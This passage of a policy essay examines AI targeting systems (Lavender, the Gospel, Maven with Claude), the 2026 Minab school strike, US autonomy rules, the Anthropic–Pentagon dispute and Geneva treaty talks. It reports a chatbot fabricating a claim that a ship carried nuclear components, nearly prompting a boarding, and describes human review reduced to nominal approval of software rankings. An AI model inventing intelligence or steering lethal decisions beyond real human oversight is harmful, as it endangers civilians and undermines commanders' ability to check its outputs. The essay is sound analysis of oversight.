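Software can also find evidence that people miss. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said that his staff had often left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it (quoted in Schogol, 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). Unread files may contain warnings, so a system that reads every file could make human review better informed as well as faster.

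### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*.

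According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat signs of rescue work as signs of militancy.

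Someone has to choose the score above which a person is marked as a target. Lowering that cut-off slightly could add thousands of names, so choosing it could affect more lives than any single approval. An officer who sees one name at a time has no way to question the cut-off.

The officers said that the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. This probably means that about one in ten people on the list was not a militant, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed. If Lavender had instead misclassified a tenth of Gaza's population of more than two million, it would have marked far more than 37,000 people.

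Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. *Lavender* (2024), an extract published by Longreads, quotes an officer who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that rate, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

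Checking that the target is male would catch a woman Lavender marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker. If most of the people wrongly listed were men, the review would have missed most of the mistakes.

The investigation also described a tracking system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when someone on Lavender's list returned home, often to his family. Twenty seconds leaves little time to consider who else is in the house, so even a correct identification could lead to an attack without anyone having properly weighed the harm to civilians.

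The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings rather than people. According to Common Dreams, it generates dozens of targets a day. An earlier +972 report, recounted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, said it did so "almost automatically" and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". A building is easier to check than a person because it stays in one place, but its use can change.

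The Israeli military disputes this picture, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Its reply is partly compatible with the officers' account, since an officer who approves a bombing after looking at a name for 20 seconds has also made the decision. The disagreement is mainly about how carefully people checked.

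The evidence on that point is serious but incomplete. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and the 20-second figure describes one officer's habit early in the war. But all six officers had first-hand experience, and several said that checks took seconds. In Shereshevsky's experiment, Israeli personnel tended to distrust a targeting system's advice. If reviews in Gaza were as hasty as the officers say, the cause may have been their orders and the length of the list more than trust in the system.

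The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had wanted to relieve people of some of this work, and described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets in a book published under a pseudonym. This supports Sparrow's view that armed forces would come to see human approval as an obstacle. But the army appears to have relieved the bottleneck by shortening human approval rather than removing it.

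### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). She describes Maven as the centre of an effort that combined hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets.

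It is harder to establish how many of these targets Maven found and how many it only organised. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, quoted by Schogol, that the military had used AI in attacking 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions over four days. The government had a reason to stress AI's importance in court because, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, it was defending a data centre of Elon Musk's by pointing to the use of his company's AI in the strikes.

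Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Brennan calls it "an additional reasoning layer". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both reports could be roughly true if Claude summarised and ranked targets that had entered Maven from other sources.

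No public evidence shows what Claude did with the file on the school in Minab, which American missiles hit that day, or whether it processed the file at all. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web. (The next section covers the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.)

### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

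The pace of the war limits how much attention each target could have received. If *p* posts approve targets without a break for *H* hours, and there are *N* targets, the average time for each target is:

*t* = *pH* / *N*

| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One post, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten posts, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| One post, 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes |
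| Ten posts, 13,000 targets in 38 days | 42 minutes |
| Ten posts, eight hours a day for three weeks before the war, 1,000 targets | 1 hour 41 minutes |

Central Command would have needed about 42 review posts staffed around the clock to spend an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets that same day.

The last row matters because nobody had to approve the whole list on 28 February. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing Washington Post reporting, so they could have vetted many of these targets thoroughly before the war. But planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, and those probably received less attention.

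The calculation leaves out other things too. Analysts and lawyers may each have spent time on a target before a commander saw it, and one approval might have covered several buildings on the same base. But officers have to sleep and attend briefings, and a target in a town needs far more thought than a radar in a desert. The 86-second figure shows how much the quality of review on such a day depends on work done beforehand, but it is not an estimate of how long anyone looked at a target.

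Despite that earlier work, the pace of the opening attack reduced the time for additional confirmations, according to officials cited in Torpey (2026), *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review of the strike on Minab.

### The school in Minab

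On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second soon struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

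The mission reported that at least 156 people were killed, most of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says 120 children died, and Torpey says at least 123. Iranian state media reported more deaths, including 168 children and 14 adults in the version Egypt Independent carried.

The building had once been inside the compound of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

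American databases still listed the site as military. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who prepared the strike. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times.

Officials had later chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software included alerts for this purpose (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for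 the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

These accounts imply different kinds of failure. Officials who dismissed an alert had been warned that the information might be wrong. Users who trusted Maven to find stale records may have assumed the records were current because they saw no alert, which is a form of automation bias. Both may have happened, perhaps to different people using different programs.

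The military had also cut its teams working on civilian harm. Across the Pentagon, they had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the information that goes into Maven. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that search the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

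That addition shows that software can be used to find reasons not to attack, which might also have helped the captain in Uruzgan, but it doesn't prove that Palantir broke any promise. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can already flag old data and prompt further checks. On this view, failing to set them up properly would itself breach the legal duty to take feasible precautions. Whether that happened at Minab depends on how the military had configured Maven, which is not public.

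### Who has answered for the strike

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, The New York Times reported. That month President Trump nevertheless told reporters he believed Iran had done it.

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had given no public answer by September, citing its continuing investigation. The investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly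 complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The UN mission reported first, on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the mission concluded that the US failure to do so "went beyond mere negligence". It said the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly.

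This finding is more serious than that of the Air Force's inspector general, who saw an honest mistake in Kabul. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission worked from interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. From these it could judge what a careful attacker would have noticed, but probably not what was on the approver's screen.

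General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, someone could explain that decision, but nine months after the strike the government had not publicly named that person, so the victims' families had nobody to question.

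### Bad intelligence or nominal approval

Some insiders say AI was not the problem, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The article points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Fecteau also blames flawed intelligence and the fog of war, and writes that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews.

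Others think that humans now have too little control. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes would follow. He also warned that software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that a design flaw can cause outsized problems.

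Outdated intelligence explains how the school got onto the list, but not why nobody took it off. One of the main purposes of approval is to catch bad information. If the approver saw only a record labeled "naval base", the approval was nominal, whether it took ten seconds or ten minutes, because the approver had too little information to catch the error. The approval would have been just as nominal if clerks had typed the list by hand.

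More time might not have saved the school. Looking the place up on a public map takes less than 86 seconds, but someone has to think of doing it. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone asked analysts to compare recent satellite pictures with older ones. AI probably made the mistake more likely by speeding up the making of the list and giving some users the impression that the software had already checked it, though on the public evidence AI was not the source of the mistake.

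Fecteau does not consider human review safe either. He fears that operators will increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". He and Feldstein disagree less than it seems, because both think that people still make the decision and worry about how much thought those people give it.

One known mistake is also weak evidence of how well people reviewed the other targets. If Minab had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the error rate would have been 0.1%, far below the 10% that officers reported for Lavender. But the White House says that all the targets in the war were legitimate, while news organisations have reported damage to other civilian facilities. Outsiders cannot count the errors without seeing the list. To judge the review, they would also need to know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected and whether they were right to reject them.

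Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software that copies existing tasks can make the same kind of error faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. His view fits Uruzgan and Kabul, where people made the assumptions without much help from software. It also suggests that the delay in publishing the Minab findings could lead to more deaths if other commands are using the same records and habits.

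Torpey describes another case, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that generated a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. Blaming old intelligence would be less convincing here because the software itself produced the false information. An approver who asked only whether the records were up to date would have missed the problem.

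### Target options within seconds

Congress discussed these risks on 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission published its findings. Witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Newer tools will make the problem harder. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) describes a tool that uses software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. An agent might search the latest images, compare the available weapons and draft a plan without anyone reading the intermediate results. Tucker notes continuing concerns about how much power these agents should have and who governs them.

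If a target list was prepared before a war, planners can reply to the 86-second calculation that they vetted the targets in advance, but that reply doesn't cover targets that software has just found. If a commander spends ten minutes on each option and a tool produces a new one every ten seconds, the commander can check only six of the 360 that arrive each hour. The commander will probably look only at those near the top of the list, so in practice the ranking would determine what happens to most targets.

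CSET suggests that decision-support systems could let the American military revisit its decades-old 72-hour timetable for planning air missions. A shorter timetable would leave less time for a target to change before the strike, for example if displaced families move into a military site. But it would also leave less time for an analyst to notice an error and reach someone who can act on it.

The benefit of more speed is not obvious in Iran. According to O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with progress towards victory. If he is right, armed forces could take more time over many fixed targets without losing much. Delay is riskier with a mobile missile launcher, which may fire or move while the commander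 is still reviewing the target.

Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of software, which can recheck the file on every target even when analysts are too tired to. But software that checks a target only against the databases used to select it is likely to repeat their mistakes. The useful evidence at Minab was in a disconnected system and on public websites, so the software would have to search those too.

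## American rules on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack by themselves. It does not cover software such as Maven, because Maven proposes targets but fires nothing. The directive is an internal order rather than a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior American officials, believe it does.

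### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has deliberately left "appropriate" vague. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon, according to a 2018 American government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service. Human judgement here means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander can therefore exercise it before launch, without approving any of the attacks that follow.

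Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision of the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the office deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". He gives the example of a future air-combat missile that recognises targets with AI. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile where communications do not work. The missile switches on its seeker, finds an aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers this enough human judgement, because one person authorised the attack and another chose to launch.

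Many of the directive's more detailed rules concern reliability. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must test it again.

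The limits on time and area help with Just Security's hard case, in which a formation of tanks scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. If the commander had confined the attack to one valley for half an hour, the drones would have to stop at the edge of the valley or when the time ran out. The limits would not settle whether the drones could attack a lone tank inside the valley that might never have belonged to the formation.

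The directive also requires training in what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Patriot crews lacked some of this in 2003, when an officer ordered launchers to be ready without realising that one would fire.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, on top of the usual checks. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the same group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these approvals if there is an "urgent military need".

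Horowitz points out that non-lethal weapons, like those defending bases and ships, do not need this extra review. Researchers can also build and test prototypes of any autonomous weapon without it, so an army could spend years developing a drone that hunts people before any senior official had to decide whether to approve it.

Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to explain why. The Pentagon must also notify Congress of waivers, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislators may therefore learn well before the public that the military has started using such a weapon.

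### The case for flexible judgement

Horowitz argues that a strict rule would demand more control than armed forces have over many ordinary weapons. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile may be unable to call it back, and nobody can recall an unguided shell. For this reason the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners favour. In his view it implies more supervision than many of today's precision weapons allow.

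Horowitz also thinks American forces in the Indo-Pacific might have to fight without reliable communications. A weapon that had to wait for human approval would then be useless, for the reasons Sparrow gave, but the two disagree about whether to build weapons that don't need approval.

As a rule of thumb, Horowitz thinks autonomy is easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". Software can learn to recognise enemy ships and aircraft quite accurately, but it is much harder to judge whether a particular person is a combatant. He would therefore expect an autonomous tank to have a narrow mission and a lot of human oversight. He can more easily imagine a commander sending an uncrewed aircraft to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The commander would be accountable for what the aircraft did.

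That last claim is the weakest part of his case. Suppose the aircraft shoots down an airliner it mistook for a bomber. The commander can explain why the mission was necessary and produce the test results, but cannot explain why the airliner was identified as a bomber, because no person made that judgment. Horowitz has shown that there would be someone to question, but if the tests were thorough, the responsibility gap remains.

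Human Rights Watch has criticised the directive since its first version. It objects that "appropriate" has no clear meaning, that officials can waive the review, and that the policy binds the Pentagon but not the CIA. It would prefer a rule requiring human control to one requiring human judgement, because a person can exercise judgement before launch and then have no power over what the weapon does. It also wants a treaty, partly because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes.

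Horowitz is right that one fixed level of supervision would not suit both a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a town. But the standard is so flexible that it is hard to say what would breach it. One officer might study every truck before approving a strike, while another sends out drones for a day to attack any trucks they find. Both could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement if their superiors agreed. The required testing would reveal an unreliable drone, but the directive sets no minimum for how much a person must know about each target.

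### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a stricter rule than the Pentagon's own. It would not let the military use its model Claude, which was already part of Maven, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons for ever.

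Neither the directive nor any American statute prohibits fully autonomous weapons as such, so the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful purpose" could include them. Just Security notes that the directive's definitions became part of the argument.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order against the company. Neither ruling decided whether a language model may choose whom to kill, because the lawsuits concerned whether the government had punished Anthropic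 unlawfully.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights its wars. Congress could have passed a law on the question, but so far it had mainly asked for reports. Without one, a supplier's terms of use were one of the few outside limits on what the military could do with the software, and the government treated them as a threat.

### New doctrine and a review of the directive

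In April the military issued new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reported envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor them. How much this changes depends on which actions the software may start. Sending a surveillance drone to look again at a road does not kill anyone. But if the software launches an attack that an officer can only call off, the officer's role has changed from approving attacks to supervising them. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight but does not replace the directive, so a new attack weapon that worked this way would still need senior review.

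In early June the President ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In the same memorandum, he gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

Three months after that deadline, the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version. The revision may be late, or it may be finished but unreleased. The 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy, but it may be incomplete.

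A revision could tighten or loosen the rules. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrow a "specific target group" has to be and decide how the policy applies to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Both changes would make it clearer when a weapon needs senior review. But the President ordered the policy review as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI, and the quickest way to do that would be to exempt more weapons from senior review or let lower-ranking officials approve them.

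### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command normally directs operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as cyber warfare. The Army, Navy and other services would each set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

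Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page plan dated 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the plan, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

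The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. The published plan does not address who should approve an attack. Because operators are expensive, the mission gives the command a reason to assign more drones to each one. An operator responsible for 20 drones, each finding a possible target every ten minutes, would have an average of 30 seconds per target, with no breaks. If the command buys drones faster than it trains operators, final human approval could become nominal even while the rule requiring it remains in place.

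That makes the command's training and doctrine at least as important as the directive. A new organisation could use them to limit how many targets an operator receives in an hour, and could measure how many of the software's mistakes its operators catch. But its leaders will have little incentive to do either if they are judged mainly on how many drones they field and how cheaply.

### What Congress may add

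Congress usually makes military policy through the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 12. The Senate committee followed on 10 June, by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The Senate committee's draft has the more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of them to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The committee is trying to regulate these weapons rather than stop them, since it also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

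The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. It would also make the standard more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something went wrong. The weapon would have to give them enough information to do this, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

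Such records would help investigators who now have to work from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. The data are easier to record than the logic. A drone can store the picture it saw, the label "missile launcher" and a confidence score, but a neural network does not produce a list of reasons. The picture might still show that a careful person would have recognized the target as a truck full of pipes.

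The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War did little to reduce the Army's confidence in the system. A database would have made those warnings harder to dismiss before the fatal shootdowns of 2003, though it would not have forced anyone to act on them.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work against a determined enemy. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress approved both, the office would take on the new duties with a third of its previous budget.

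Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision that would require weapons to be designed and used in a way that lets commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). This is better than only naming an officer to take the blame, because it also places a duty on designers. But the phrase is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels", and an operator with 30 seconds per target might be legally responsible for a mistake they could not have prevented.

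The draft's clearest prohibition would forbid using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons are also the only area in which American policy has explicitly promised a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, which Horowitz quotes, applied that promise to all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. The draft is narrower because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who personally decided to launch, but relied on a false warning from software, would comply with it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out.

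The House committee's text would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission-planning software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The extension could bring systems such as Maven under the directive, and might require testing whether users notice outdated records. The Senate's rules on supervising weapons would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the Tomahawk missiles flew to targets that people had chosen.

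None of this was law by early December. Both chambers released versions of the bill on 8 December but still had differences to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The House committee presented its 4,110-page version as final, but the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one, but committee proposals often change or disappear in final negotiations.

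The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains provisions that encourage autonomy, including autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels and standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

### Whether the rules keep people approving attacks

Neither the directive nor the Senate draft would stop the military from replacing human approval with human supervision. The table shows how each applies to three ways of using an attack drone.

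| How the drone attacks | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software attacks while a person watches and can stop it | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review, with records and a means of stopping it |
| Software attacks and nobody can intervene | Allowed after senior review | Doubtful, because people must be able to supervise the drone and end its attack |

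The Senate draft would thus impose a real restriction, with a minimum close to "on the loop". A strict reading might rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch. But the minimum could be lower than it looks, because the Pentagon would probably argue that a timer or a boundary programmed before launch is a means of ending an attack. If officials accepted that argument, a drone could hunt for targets without a radio link and still comply.

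The senior review is a real but procedural obstacle. Four officials have to agree at one stage or the other, and all of them work for a defence secretary who wants more autonomous weapons sooner. The review may improve a weapon's testing without preventing its use.

Even so, the United States does not seem to have used all the freedom the directive gives it. Just Security found no reports that the military had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though officials have not said outright that it has none. Some projects under development, such as an armed autonomous jet ski called Project Whiplash, could eventually become such weapons. No prohibition requires this restraint, so it must have another cause, perhaps the limits of the technology or the caution of commanders.

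Horowitz suggests another cause. He complains that the mistaken belief in a human-in-the-loop rule has created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomous weapons. If so, the misunderstanding has done more than the policy to preserve human approval, and his campaign to correct it would weaken some of that protection. Admiral Cooper's promise during the war on Iran that humans would always make the final decision was also stricter than the directive, so a later commander could drop it without breaking any rule.

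Official policy also allows for the competition Sparrow described. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia has probably developed one already, the V2U. If the Pentagon decides to follow, it can do so under the present directive by obtaining the required signatures or a waiver from the deputy secretary.

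## The Geneva talks on a treaty

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time. A treaty would be harder to change and would bind other countries too. This matters for Sparrow's argument about competition, because an army loses less by waiting for human approval if its enemies must also wait. Governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014.

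### The convention and its consensus rule

The convention, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which members can add protocols. Each protocol bans or restricts a kind of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. The latest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol that all the others want.

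The campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats took it up at the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons a year later. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a button in response to a computer prompt without understanding the attack. The phrase spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on how much control it required.

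In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of their own delegates, to work on the subject. By 2025 its drafts used a new phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A group of states reported "growing convergence" around it in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The phrase combines the campaigners' "control" with the "judgement" that the United States prefers. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive.

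### What the draft would require

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, sets out the proposed limits in detail, though delegates changed some of its wording before September.

The December text covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". It would allow many of these weapons, within limits. The table shows how those limits would apply to an invented mission in which a commander sends drones to hunt military trucks.

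| What the December text would limit or require | How a commander might comply |
|---|---|
| Types of target | The drones may attack military trucks and nothing else |
| Area | They must stay within one valley |
| Duration | They must stop after 30 minutes |
| Number of attacks | They may make no more than 20 |
| Changes during the mission | The software cannot significantly alter these limits unless a person intervenes |
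| Deactivation | A person can switch the drones off in time, or they destroy or disable themselves |

The text does not require a person to approve each attack. If it did, its limit on how many attacks a weapon may make "autonomously" would be pointless. In the example, one order could lead to 20 strikes on trucks that no person had seen. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked members in 2025 whether the law always required direct control when a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people could exercise control earlier. An automatic United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate as saying, on the day the experts finished, that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control".

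The December text also does not always require that someone be able to intervene. It allows a self-destruct mechanism instead of an off switch, so a drone beyond radio range could comply if it blew itself up after half an hour. Most of the limits are also things that states "should" ensure. The firmest rule forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A government might defend something like the reported test near Bakhmut by arguing that the drones searched a small area for a short time, but it would struggle to show that they would have spared a surrendering soldier.

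Earlier drafts were stricter about the quality of human involvement. A July 2024 draft also counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation", a passage that Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed as a way to close loopholes. A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 text has neither provision. It describes such control as "needed", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the text does not make clear that a weapon without such control would be illegal.

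Dropping the words about nominal input matters most for weapons that require final human approval. A weapon that cannot fire until an operator presses a button arguably falls outside the definition, even if the operator has only two seconds and a blurred picture. Software such as Maven, which only recommends targets, falls outside it too. Under the text, states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but only in the weapons it covers.

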